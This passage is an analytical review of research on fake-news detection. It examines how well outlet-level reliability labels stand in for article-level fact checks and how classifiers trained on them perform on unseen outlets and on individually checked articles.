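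How well an outlet label appears to work depends heavily on the outlets being compared. In September 2016, BuzzFeed News checked every post that nine political Facebook pages published over seven weekdays: three mainstream pages, three strongly partisan pages on the right and three on the left. Reporters rated 38% of right-wing posts (251 of 666), 19% of left-wing posts (90 of 471) and 0.7% of mainstream posts (8 of 1,145) as mixed or mostly false. Most of those eight mainstream posts repeated a single unconfirmed report that George H. W. Bush would vote for Hillary Clinton.

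If one treats the six partisan pages as the unreliable outlets, the two studies compare like this:

| | BuzzFeed News | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misleading items that came from unreliable outlets | 98% | 62% |
| Share of unreliable outlets' items that were misleading | 30% | 32% |

When mainstream pages are the comparison, nearly all the misleading posts come from outlets labeled unreliable. But using this comparison hardly changes the chance that any one post from an unreliable outlet is misleading. Even Freedom Daily, the least accurate page, had only 46% of its posts rated false or mixed. This fits the theoretical case for outlet labels, in which a label can help readers decide where to look first for misleading articles, even if most articles from the outlets labeled unreliable are not misleading.

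The best result for outlet labels comes from Twitter. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, collected tweets about COVID-19 vaccines between December 2020 and February 2021. They gave each tweet that linked to a news site the label of that site, using lists of 1,380 unreliable and 124 reliable outlets. They then hand-labelled 256 tweets found by searching for matches to fact-checked claims or news reports, and another 150 drawn from the whole collection. The outlet label was wrong for 44 of the 256 (17%) and 23 of the 150 (15%). Some of these errors arose because a user linked to an article to dispute or distort it, which can't happen when the article itself is being labelled.

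The 17% error rate is far below Park and colleagues' 49%, and several features of the study help explain the difference. Vaccine falsehoods may have been concentrated at particular sites, and the reliable list contained outlets with strong records for accuracy. The test was also not fully independent of the ratings. Many of the true claims came from the Associated Press and NPR, and people who tweet a story from those newsrooms are likely to link to a highly rated outlet. NewsGuard supplied both false claims for the search and part of the list of unreliable sites. When annotators found no evidence about a tweet, the guidelines let them consider its outlet label. The true error rate was probably higher than 17%, but the paper doesn't show how much higher.

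Sharma and colleagues treated the outlet labels as provisional. They trained a detector on the labels, then flagged tweets where its prediction was uncertain or differed from the label, or where the user belonged to a community that mostly shared the opposite kind of outlet. This flagged 93 of the 256 tweets, including 37 of the 44 with wrong labels. A person could therefore catch most of the mistakes by rechecking about a third of the tweets.

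Selecting articles by fact-checked claims can also make reliable outlets look inaccurate. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) covers 317,000 medical articles and uses models to match them with fact-checked claims. Among the matches from reliable sources, 17% were labeled false and 20% true, with the rest unknown. These figures describe articles that touch on disputed claims, which are a small and unusual part of what a reliable medical site publishes, and some of the models' matches were wrong.

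### Consistent ratings and wrong article labels

Organisations that rate news outlets largely agree about which are better. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 web domains. The sets included NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and a panel of professional fact-checkers. Correlations between pairs of sets ran from 0.32 to 0.86, although the raters used different criteria. After statistically estimating the missing ratings, the researchers found that a single underlying score, which they publish as a combined rating, accounted for 68% of the variation. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* has since applied a similar approach to 24,000 domains.

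The sets of ratings agree only on how domains rank, so a cut-off chosen for one set doesn't carry over to another. With a cut-off of 0.60 on a 0-to-1 scale, 80% of the domains rated by the fact-checkers count as unreliable, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media do, partly because the two rated different domains. Raters can also disagree about the same outlet. For example, Common Dreams gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

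Lin and colleagues suggest that agreement among raters is a sign that the differences between outlets are real. It is decent evidence of that, although they acknowledge that a bias common to all the raters would survive in the combined score. Agreement about outlets says nothing about how much articles vary within each outlet. With *V* for an article's veracity and *S* for its outlet, as before, the total variation splits into two parts:

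$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[V \mid S]\big)}_{\text{between outlets}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid S)\big]}_{\text{within outlets}}$$

In Park and colleagues' 662 articles, about 22% of the variation in the coders' verdicts lies between outlets and 78% within them. An outlet rating can explain only the variation between outlets. If an ideal rater knew each outlet's true record and labelled it by the verdict most of its articles received, those labels would be correct for 78% of the articles, only seven points better than calling every article true. Adding more such raters would not improve this result, because they would all assign the same labels.

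The real-or-fake label based on NewsGuard's ratings explains less than 1% of the variation, though an outlet label could have explained up to 22%. Part of this gap comes from reducing a rating to two classes. Part may come from the ratings' other criteria, such as disclosure of ownership, and from the short sample, since ten days of political stories may not reflect an outlet's record over several years. Replacing NewsGuard's ratings with Lin and colleagues' combined score might close some of the gap, but no outlet label can explain the other 78%.

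Lin and colleagues acknowledge that outlets rarely, if ever, publish content of uniform quality, and that low-quality sites often reprint agency copy. They recommend domain ratings as a way to trade some precision for scale. This tradeoff works well when the question is about outlets. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) uses NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to study visits to unreliable sites, and *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) uses domain ratings to compare what people share on seven social media platforms. A visit to Infowars is a visit to an unreliable outlet even if the article was accurate, so applying the outlet's label to the visit introduces no error.

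Such a count is misleading if someone reads it as exposure to false articles. At Park and colleagues' rates, 100 articles from outlets rated fake would include about 32 misleading ones, and 100 from outlets rated real would include about 24. At the rates BuzzFeed News found, the figures would be 30 for the partisan pages and fewer than one for the mainstream pages. To estimate how many visits were to false articles, a researcher needs a checked sample from the outlets in question, though a few hundred articles may be enough to estimate an average rate.

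Aslett and colleagues used both kinds of label in a study of whether searching online helps people judge news stories. They took popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets and paid professional fact-checkers to judge each one, because articles from suspect sites are not all false. They used NewsGuard's outlet ratings for the pages that Google returned, which were far too many to check individually. At least one unreliable outlet appeared in the results for 38% of people who searched about a false or misleading article, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

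## Tests on outlets the model has never seen

Outlet labels often disagree with checks of individual articles, but a model trained on the labels could still learn something that carries over from one publisher to another. Researchers can test for this without checking any facts, by training the model on some outlets and testing it on others.

Suppose a collection has ten outlets with 100 articles each, and every article carries its outlet's label. In a random split, a researcher trains on 800 articles drawn at random and tests on the remaining 200. Each outlet then has about 80 articles in training and 20 in the test, so memorising outlet labels helps the detector. In a held-out-outlet split, the researcher trains on all the articles from eight outlets and tests on those from the other two, so memorised labels don't help.

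Zhou and colleagues ran both splits on NELA-GT-2018, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing scores 50%. They repeated the held-out-outlet split five times with different outlets. They also tested logistic regression alongside RoBERTa. Logistic regression gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with shuffled labels.

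| Model and input | Random split | Held-out outlets (standard deviation) | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% (4.1) | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% (4.3) | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% (11.9) | 95.0% |

Every model did worse on outlets it hadn't seen. RoBERTa with full articles dropped about 17 percentage points, to an average accuracy of 80.4%, but its accuracy ranged from below 60% to over 90% across the five splits. With so few splits, that average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop is very likely real but its size is uncertain. A researcher who tried only one split could have concluded that the model transfers well or that it barely works.

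### What shuffled labels show

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues kept the random split but reassigned the outlets' labels at random. All articles from one outlet still shared a label, but the label was now unrelated to the outlet's reputation. To predict it for a new article, a model had to identify the outlet from the text and apply the label it had learned for that outlet. RoBERTa with full articles predicted the label correctly 95.0% of the time, two points below its score with the real labels.

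This shows that a model can get a very high score on a random split just by memorising outlets. A model with 97% accuracy on such a split may therefore have learned nothing about reliability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their models "are just memorizing the site identities", but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a model that can memorise arbitrary labels may still use more general features when the labels are real.

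The paper's own results suggest that its models learn more than a list of outlets. A memorised list is no help with a new outlet, yet RoBERTa scored 30 points above guessing on the held-out ones. The real labels were also easier to learn than the shuffled ones. With full articles, RoBERTa's error rate was 5.0% on the shuffled labels and 3.1% on the real ones, a reduction of 38%. For the title-only models, the reductions were 42% for RoBERTa and 33% for logistic regression. So outlets with the same reputation share something that a random group of outlets lacks, though it need not be how truthful they are.

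### Why some unseen outlets are easier

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model does well on a new outlet when it resembles a training outlet with the same label. They averaged RoBERTa's internal representation of each outlet's articles, measured the distances *d* between outlets, and calculated a ratio for each test outlet *s*:

$$\text{similarity}(s) = \frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label}}{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training outlet with the same label}}$$

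A ratio above 1 means that the closest training outlet has the same label as *s*. The ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten test outlets on which RoBERTa was most accurate and 5.8 for the ten on which it was least accurate. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern.

This fits their explanation, but the evidence is partly circular. The distances come from the classifier itself, and training had pushed it to place reliable and unreliable articles far apart. If it mistakes an unreliable outlet for a reliable one, that outlet will probably be close to reliable training outlets in its representation, whatever the articles are like. A few very large ratios can also dominate an average, which may be why even the ten worst outlets averaged well above 1. Distances from a model that had never seen the reliability labels would be a better test.

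Zhou and colleagues reasonably expect newly founded unreliable sites to differ from the old ones, so accuracy in real use may be closer to the worst splits than to the average. They also tried training a model to bring outlets with the same label closer together, but early results showed no clear improvement.

### The same drop with other models and data

Classifiers other than RoBERTa also do worse on unseen outlets. In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) obtained the code for five published classifiers and tested them with MBFC's labels. They removed 4,100 outlet names and related phrases from the articles, trained on 90% of the outlets and tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. On NELA-GT-2018, a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.97 with a random split of the articles and 0.72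 on unseen outlets.

They suspect that each outlet's writing habits survived the removal of names. The *New York Times*, for instance, uses "Mr." when referring to the US president. Verma found that deleting individual words helps little in the ISOT corpus, where all the "real" articles come from Reuters. A linear classifier still had an F1 of 0.98 after the agency's name, the subject tags and duplicate articles were removed, and 0.93 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights. The publisher's style is spread over so many ordinary words that deleting names can't remove it.

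One of Bozarth and Budak's classifiers uses no vocabulary features, only measures of style and psychology such as exclamation marks, verb tense, readability and sentiment. Its AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.73, and they suggest that such features depend less on particular sites. But this result comes from a different dataset, made up of articles about the candidates in the 2016 US election. Half of its 1,390 outlets had 13 articles or fewer, whereas the median outlet in the part of NELA-GT-2018 they used had about 1,100. A model can't learn much about an outlet's habits from 13 articles, so the data may explain the smaller drop as much as the features do.

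In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers repeated Zhou and colleagues' comparison on English-language articles from NELA-GT-2019. Logistic regression fell from 83.8% on a random split to 74.5% on unseen outlets. DistilBERT, a compact language model, fell from 91.3% to 75.4%. The unseen-outlet scores come from a single split, and Zhou and colleagues' results show how much such scores can depend on which outlets are in the test set.

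The stronger model's lead shrank from almost 8 points to 1. In Zhou and colleagues' title-only models, RoBERTa's lead over logistic regression similarly fell from 8 points to 3. Verma compared DistilBERT with a linear model on new topics instead of new outlets. DistilBERT's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points, and the linear model's fell by 5.2. Much of a more powerful model's advantage on a random split seems to come from learning the publishers and topics in the training data in more detail.

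In Bašić and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on the random split, the 50 features with the most weight included outlet names. "Tass", the Russian state news agency, ranked third, "AP" seventh and "natural news" ninth. Some names, such as CNN, may be on the list because other outlets write about them. The team also analyzed the classifier with SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's predictions. Of these names, only Tass was in the top 50 according to SHAP, at number 30. Someone who used SHAP alone would have missed most of the evidence that the classifier relied on outlets.

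### Reliable news from another country

A model that had learned to recognise accurate reporting should work about as well on British outlets as on American ones. Horne, Gruppi and Adalı (2020), in *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?*, tested this with five reliable American outlets, including NPR and *USA Today*, five reliable British ones, including the BBC and the *Guardian*, and five unreliable ones, including Infowars. They took 1,000 articles from each. They trained models to separate one country's reliable outlets from the unreliable ones, then tested them on the other country's reliable outlets.

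The models used either 194 measures of style, complexity, bias, emotion and moral language, or an automatic summary of each article as 100 numbers, called Doc2Vec. The classifiers were random forests, in which many decision trees vote, and support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the widest boundary between two classes. These are four of the combinations:

| Model | Reliable outlets in training | New articles, familiar outlets | Unseen outlets | Other country's reliable outlets |
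|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, style measures | US | 90.4% | 66.5% | 48.8% |
| Random forest, style measures | UK | 87.3% | 68.9% | 78.4% |
| Random forest, rescaled style measures | UK | 85.4% | 44.0% | 82.0% |
| SVM, Doc2Vec | UK | 88.4% | 85.7% | 53.2% |

The random forest in the first row classified about half of the articles from the BBC, the *Guardian* and three other British outlets as unreliable. It had learned what separates five American newsrooms from five unreliable sites, and those differences often didn't apply to British newsrooms.

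The models ranked in almost the opposite order on the two kinds of unseen outlet. The SVM did best on unseen outlets in general but recognised only 53% of the reliable American articles. The random forest in the third row did worse than guessing on unseen outlets but recognised 82% of those articles. The country test contains no unreliable articles, so a model can do well on it by calling most articles reliable. Horne and colleagues found that the random forests' difficulty with unseen outlets came mainly from the unreliable ones, which the other models also misjudged more often than reliable ones.

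They attribute this partly to the wide range of writing styles among unreliable sites, many of which have no style guide or copy editors. Bašić and colleagues' DistilBERT shows the same imbalance, correctly classifying 85% of the articles from unseen reliable outlets but only 65% of those from unseen unreliable ones.

These figures are rough because each class has only five outlets. Each test of a one-country model on unseen outlets used only two, and the standard deviations range from 8 to 37 points. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work with similar models and much more data did far better on unseen outlets, and they expect more varied training data to help.

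Some reliable outlets also get more false alarms than others. All five of Bozarth and Budak's classifiers flagged unseen credible outlets more often if they leaned right, and four of the five did so if the outlets were small. The political gap was 10 points for the style-based classifier and 40 points for one that looks only at which Twitter users shared an article. Bozarth and Budak offer two explanations. The training data had few left-leaning fake sites, so a model could associate right-leaning news with unreliability. Alternatively, some credible right-leaning outlets may have repeated false claims, in which case the outlet labels are at fault rather than the classifiers.

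### More outlets and masked names

The largest test of this kind uses misinfo-general, the cleaned and masked collection of 4.2 million articles that Verhoeven and colleagues built from the NELA data, which covers 488 outlets. They tested a baseline model on six kinds of change: time, events, topics, publishers, political leaning and type of misinformation. These are its Matthews correlations (MCC) when they held out different groups of outlets:

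| Held-out outlets | Familiar outlets | Held-out outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen outlets, those with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outlets that MBFC lists as "Questionable" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The model's performance fell much less on new outlets of all kinds than on outlets that differed systematically from those in training. Choosing held-out outlets at random usually leaves similar ones in training, with the same politics and the same sort of misinformation. A random split can therefore overstate how well a model would handle a kind of outlet absent from training.

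Part of such a drop may come from the cut-off between "reliable" and "unreliable" rather than from what the model has learned. When Verma tested a linear classifier on new topics, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The new topics had a different share of fake articles, and when Verma corrected for this, F1 rose to 0.94. MCC also depends on the cut-off, so the 0.19 for right-leaning outlets may understate how well the model could rank their articles. A score like AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would show whether it does.

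Verhoeven and colleagues found that time mattered less than they expected, as long as the publishers stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues also saw no clear decline when they tested models trained on 2018 articles against articles from each month of 2019. Schlicht, Sezerer and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims*, point out that a test on later articles is easier because the same outlets recur. An outlet's style and favourite subjects mostly stay the same even as events change.

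Verhoeven and colleagues' results count against the idea that these models only memorise outlets. Their model for naming the publisher reached an MCC of 0.18, far worse than Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa, which recalled arbitrary outlet labels 95% of the time. But naming the publisher is a harder task, so repeating the shuffled-label experiment on the masked articles would give a fairer comparison.

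The drop on unseen outlets also looks smaller in misinfo-general, because Verhoeven and colleagues' model does much worse on familiar outlets than Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa, as one would expect if masking took away an easy shortcut. The two sets of results can be roughly compared by converting accuracy to MCC, which equals twice the accuracy minus one if the test set is balanced and errors are equally common in both classes. By that conversion, RoBERTa fell by 0.33, from 0.94 to 0.61, while Verhoeven and colleagues' model fell by 0.11, to 0.37. Verhoeven and colleagues' data also differ in that the reliable class includes borderline publishers such as the *Daily Mail*, and the unseen outlets are the ones that published least.

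Detectors do better on unseen outlets when they are trained on a wider variety of outlets. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on a single outlet per class, the performance gap between familiar and unseen outlets was about 0.5, and it fell to about 0.1 when they used all the available outlets. With one outlet per class, any habit of that outlet, such as a phrase at the end of each article, predicts the label perfectly. With hundreds of outlets, the same phrase appears in only a small part of the class, so the model does better by learning features that many outlets in the class share.

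Adding articles from the same outlets doesn't have this effect. Bašić and colleagues found in early experiments that ten times as much data made little difference to their models. A training set with a few articles from each of many outlets is probably more useful than one with thousands from each of a few, and the outlets should vary in politics, country and type of misinformation.

### Truth or a shared style

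Training on varied outlets pushes a model towards features that unreliable outlets share, but these features may reflect style, genre or topic rather than false reporting. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared articles from five propaganda sites with articles from established newspapers. An automatic classifier labelled more than three quarters of the propaganda articles as opinion, while straight reporting was over six times as common in the newspapers. A model that had learned to tell opinion from reporting would do well on a sixth propaganda site of the same kind without checking any facts. RoBERTa separated the English articles with 99.7% accuracy on a conventional test. Faye and colleagues regard this result as suspicious, and they went on to test their models on unseen sources.

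Testing a model on outlets it has never seen can't show whether it has learned style or truth, because the test articles are also labeled by outlet. The model's score still rises when it calls an accurate article from an unreliable outlet "unreliable", and falls when it says the same of an invented story from a reputable newspaper.

A perfect truth detector's score on this test follows from the audits of individual articles. Park and colleagues found that 32% of articles from outlets rated fake were false or misleading, compared with 24% from outlets rated real. At those rates, a perfect detector would agree with the outlet labels on 32% of articles from the fake-rated outlets and 76% from the real-rated ones, for an accuracy of 54% on a balanced test set. At the rates BuzzFeed News found for partisan and mainstream Facebook pages, its accuracy would be 65%.

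Logistic regression on titles alone got 67% on Zhou and colleagues' unseen outlets, more than a perfect fact-checker would score by this measure. RoBERTa got 80%. For a perfect fact-checker to match that, 60% of the articles at unreliable outlets would have to be false, about twice the share either audit found. The audits cover different outlets from Zhou and colleagues' test, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that a good part of what carries over to new outlets reflects the type of publisher, not whether the article is true.

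Poor results are just as hard to interpret. In Park and colleagues' sample, articles from right-leaning outlets rated fake were false slightly less often than articles from right-leaning outlets rated real. A perfect truth detector would therefore have had an MCC just below zero on those articles when scored against the outlet ratings. So the fall to 0.19 on right-leaning outlets may not mean that the model fails to recognise unreliable news across the political divide. Testing whether a model recognises false articles requires articles that have been labelled individually.

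However, the held-out-outlet split is the right test for predicting a new outlet's rating, and outlet labels do fairly well on it. Zhou and colleagues had RoBERTa classify every article from an unseen outlet and gave the outlet the most common answer. This was right for 85% of outlets when the model read full articles and 88% when it read only titles, compared with 69% for always choosing the more common class. Bozarth and Budak suggest using a classifier that misses few fake sites to list suspects, and having people review each one. Zhou and colleagues' model made more mistakes on sites with fewer than 100 articles, so predicting ratings this way works less well for the outlets that most need them, such as new sites that may have published only a handful of articles.

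## Tests of outlet-trained models on individually checked news

In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) trained a model on outlet labels and tested it on individually checked articles. They wanted to know whether such a model learns how certain publishers write or what misleading articles have in common.

The training data was a collection of about 20,000 articles that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues had gathered from eight sources. Each article is labeled by its source as trusted news (Gigaword, an archive of news agency reports), satire (such as *The Onion*), hoaxes (American News and DC Gazette) or propaganda (Natural News and Activist Report). The best model was a support vector machine whose only input was which words an article uses. Its F1 was 0.96 on the data used for tuning and 0.75 on the collection's test articles, which come from different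 websites.

The first set of checked articles came from the Facebook posts that BuzzFeed News examined in 2016, all about the US election. Of the 1,380 articles, 1,090 were mostly true, 170 mixed and 64 mostly false, and 56 had no factual content. The model's most common label was "hoax" in all four groups. It labeled a larger share of the mostly true articles "trusted" than of the mostly false ones, but Torabi Asr and Taboada describe the difference as negligible.

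For the second set, they collected about 4,000 links from the fact-checking site Snopes. Many of the links led to background reading instead of the article that had spread the claim. Two annotators sorted a sample of 312 links and disagreed on almost half, so a third annotator made the final decision. That left 145 usable articles on many subjects. The model did better on this set, and its "hoax" and "propaganda" answers corresponded well to verdicts of false and mostly false.

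Torabi Asr and Taboada attribute the difference to topic. If false stories tend to cover the same subjects as hoax sites, a model can find some of them by subject alone, but not when every article is about the same election. This explanation fits a third test, in which the model gave a similar mix of labels to the satirical and legitimate articles in a set of 360 matched by topic. The Snopes articles may also have been easier because Snopes concentrates on viral rumours, which hoax sites specialise in.

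### How strong the correlation was

The model's labels correlated significantly with the true ones in all four test sets (*p* < 0.001), which Torabi Asr and Taboada acknowledge in a footnote. Their chi-square test shows that two sets of categories are related, but a large sample can make a very weak relationship significant. Cramér's *V* measures its strength on a scale from 0 to 1. For *N* articles in a table with *r* rows and *c* columns,

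$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

With four verdicts and four model labels, χ² must reach 27.9 for *p* = 0.001. In the 1,380 BuzzFeed articles, a *V* of 0.08 would be enough, but an association that weak is not very useful. In the 145 Snopes articles, with five verdicts, *V* must be at least 0.28. The footnote is therefore good evidence that the model learned something relevant to the Snopes articles from outlet labels, but we can learn little from it about the election articles.

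The model's poor result on election news apparently reflects a failure to tell partisan pages from mainstream ones, as well as a failure to judge truth. Nearly all the misleading posts in BuzzFeed's study came from six partisan pages, so a model that could make that distinction would have separated the verdicts fairly well without judging any article. This model had only one trusted source to learn from, an archive of news agency copy, which may not have looked much like articles from mainstream websites. Verhoeven and colleagues found that models trained on a single outlet per class transfer badly, so testing a model trained on hundreds of outlets would be fairer.

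Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, trained models on a larger dataset, the NELA collections for 2020 and 2021, and tested them on manually labelled articles from Facebook. They too found that models based on words had clear limits. As alternatives, they tried measures of style and what they call "social-monetisation" features, such as advertisements, external links and sharing buttons. These features may transfer well but still describe the outlet more than the article, because the advertisements on a page reflect how its publisher makes money.

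### The best recent result for outlet labels

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, give the strongest recent evidence that outlet labels transfer. They trained BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, on NELA-GT-2019 after dropping outlets with mixed or missing ratings. This left 445,655 articles from reliable outlets and 125,999 from unreliable ones. They tested it on three datasets that they describe as having article-level labels: a dataset from a Kaggle data science competition, FakeNewsNet and ISOT. For comparison, they trained BERT on each of these datasets and asked LLaMA 3.1, a general language model, to classify the articles without training for the task.

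The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake articles:

| Model | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| BERT trained on FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| BERT trained on ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| BERT trained on NELA outlet labels | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| LLaMA 3.1, no training | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.851 |

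On every test set, the outlet-trained model beat the models trained on the other two datasets. On Kaggle, it also beat the model trained on Kaggle's own articles. When Kishi and colleagues added the NELA articles and their outlet labels to each small training set, F1 rose by an average of 27.0 points on the other two datasets and fell by 0.7 points on the model's own dataset.

The labels seem to be responsible for this gain. Kishi and colleagues also added the NELA articles without labels, using a method that trains the model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. They report that this lowered F1 on the other datasets by about one point on average, so the extra text alone didn't help, at least with this method.

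The 27-point average gain also reflects how badly the models trained only on the small datasets did. A coin toss gives a macro-F1 of 0.50 on a balanced set and about 0.47 on FakeNewsNet, where roughly three quarters of the articles are real. In five of the six pairings where the training and test datasets differed, the model without NELA scored below a coin toss. The ISOT-trained model's scores of 0.354 and 0.224 are close to the result of giving every article the same label. Leaving ISOT out of both training and testing reduces the average gain to 16.9 points. On Kaggle and FakeNewsNet, the models with NELA labels score 10 to 20 points above a coin toss, a real but modest improvement.

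The small datasets also contributed little to the combined models, which on average scored about one point lower on unfamiliar datasets than the model trained on NELA alone. This is a good reason to choose outlet labels for training, but a weaker reason to use the resulting model, because LLaMA 3.1 did just as well on Kaggle and FakeNewsNet without being trained on any of the labels. LLaMA may have had some advantage because its own training data covered particular outlets or even included these public datasets. On FakeNewsNet, the outlet-trained model was right 63.7% of the time, while always answering "real" would be right about 75% of the time.

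The outlet-trained model clearly outperforms LLaMA only on ISOT, where it scores 0.961 against 0.851. ISOT is also the dataset whose labels follow outlets most closely.

### Outlet labels inside article-level datasets

All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) describes the fake ones as coming from websites that PolitiFact (a fact-checking organisation) and Wikipedia flagged as unreliable. Both halves of ISOT therefore have outlet labels. Kishi and colleagues call the set unsuitable for testing generalisation, but they list it among the sets with article-level labels and include it in the 27-point average. The F1 of 0.961 on ISOT shows that the difference between reliable and unreliable outlets in NELA also separates Reuters from a group of flagged sites.

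Verma tested ISOT-trained models on labels that can't depend on the outlet in this way. The test set was 1,267 short political statements from LIAR, a collection of claims that PolitiFact has checked. Three models, including DistilBERT, had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be correct 56% of the time. The statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average about 415, and Verma acknowledges that this change of format could explain part of the failure.

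*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) combines individually checked articles with articles labeled by outlet. Its political stories came from PolitiFact, which had judged both the real and the fake ones. For entertainment news, the team used GossipCop, which scored stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). About 90% of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, leaving few real ones to collect, so the team downloaded articles from the entertainment site E! Online and labeled all of them real. In the original count, 16,817 of the dataset's 17,441 real articles (96%) were entertainment stories. Zhou and colleagues list FakeNewsNet as an article-level dataset, which is accurate for its fake articles, but almost all of its real ones were labeled by outlet.

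Some of the articles labelled fake may also not be the stories GossipCop debunked. GossipCop didn't link to those stories, so Shu and colleagues searched for them on Google. GossipCop's headlines usually stated the correction, for example that Jennifer Aniston was not wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring, so the software had to remove the "not" before searching. Zhou and colleagues found a few articles that didn't fit their labels. In one case, a page of celebrities' tweets after a terror attack in New York was labelled unreliable, probably because the search had returned the wrong article.

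The origin of the Kaggle labels is harder to establish. *RELIANCE* (2024) describes the Kaggle dataset's fake articles as coming from unreliable websites identified by PolitiFact and Wikipedia, but this may be a mix-up, because ISOT is usually described in almost the same way. The Kaggle-trained model scores 0.816 on ISOT, by far the best transfer between any two of the small datasets. This would be expected if both datasets label articles by source, but a shared focus on politics could have the same effect.

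Kishi and colleagues also don't explain where their test labels came from, though organisers of such competitions usually keep them private. A BERT model trained on 20,800 articles from the same collection reached only 0.631. Kishi and colleagues suggest that the competition's fixed split prevented information from leaking between training and test articles, which could explain a low score, but so could errors in the test labels. Until someone traces these labels, the 0.671 on Kaggle is weak evidence about whether detectors learn truth.

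### Tweets labelled by account

Helmstetter and Paulheim (2021), in *Collecting a Large Scale Dataset for Classifying Fake News Tweets*, argue that wrong source labels needn't ruin a model. They collected 401,414 tweets from 65 untrustworthy and 46 trustworthy sources and gave each tweet its source's label. In a sample of tweets labelled fake, 15% were fake news, 40% were real news, 27% weren't news and 18% were unclear.

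They expected the large number of trustworthy tweets to correct for this. If eight trustworthy accounts and two untrustworthy ones tweet the same true story, a reasonable classifier learns to label it real with 80% confidence. Only untrustworthy accounts tweet an invented story. Source labels can therefore approximate a truth label for each story, provided that reliable outlets also cover the true stories that unreliable ones carry. If a story breaks after training, the model has no such coverage to learn from and has to classify the story by its resemblance to older ones.

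The test used 232 tweets. Journalists at PolitiFact had judged 116 of them fake, and these came from sources outside the training data. The other 116 came from the trustworthy accounts and were chosen because their wording was closest to that of the fake ones. This matching made it harder for a model to tell real from fake by topic alone. But nobody checked the tweets labeled real individually, so half of the test labels are based only on the source's reputation.

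The best model had an F1 of 0.77 on fake tweets when it used only the tweet, compared with 0.67 for labelling everything fake. It caught 87 of the 116 fake tweets and wrongly flagged 23 of the others. This is a good result for source labels, because the checked falsehoods came from unfamiliar sources. However, the test contains no true tweets from untrustworthy accounts, which source labels teach a model to label as fake.

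Adding information about the account, such as its age and how many users' lists included it, raised F1 to 0.90. This score is less informative because the model could recognise accounts it had learned to classify as trustworthy. Helmstetter and Paulheim had removed the 116 real test tweets from the training data but kept other tweets from the same accounts.

Models trained on the 232 hand-labelled tweets did about as well when tested on tweets left out of training, with F1 scores of 0.78 from the tweet alone and 0.89 with account information. The best scores, 0.82 and 0.92, came from combining the two collections. Helmstetter and Paulheim used the text of the large collection, without its source labels, to build numerical summaries of wording and topic, and then used the small collection to train the models to recognize fake news.

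### Outlet labels against article labels

In *Detecting Bias in News Article Content with Machine Learning*, Martindale trained one set of models on about 20,000 NELA articles with outlet labels and another on 1,600 articles that the makers of the Media Bias Chart had scored individually. On the individually scored articles, the outlet-trained models classified reliability correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the article-trained models.

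A five-point gap is small given how much cheaper outlet labels are. It probably also overstates the benefit of article labels, because the article-trained models were trained and tested on articles from the same collection, with the same raters and perhaps the same outlets. But the Media Bias Chart's scores are reliability ratings, not fact-check results, and people rating an article's reliability may react to tone and sourcing much as outlet raters do. Martindale also doesn't report how many of the 1,600 articles were reliable, so it is unclear how much better 73.6% is than always guessing the more common label.

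When Martindale kept individual outlets out of training, the models' accuracy on them ranged from 5% to 97%. At 5%, a model almost always gave an outlet's articles the opposite of their label. In the experiments on political bias, reversing the labels of outlets with accuracy below 25% raised accuracy on the individually scored articles from 67.5% to 69.9%. Some outlet labels were probably wrong for most of the outlet's articles.

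### Credibility signals instead of outlet labels

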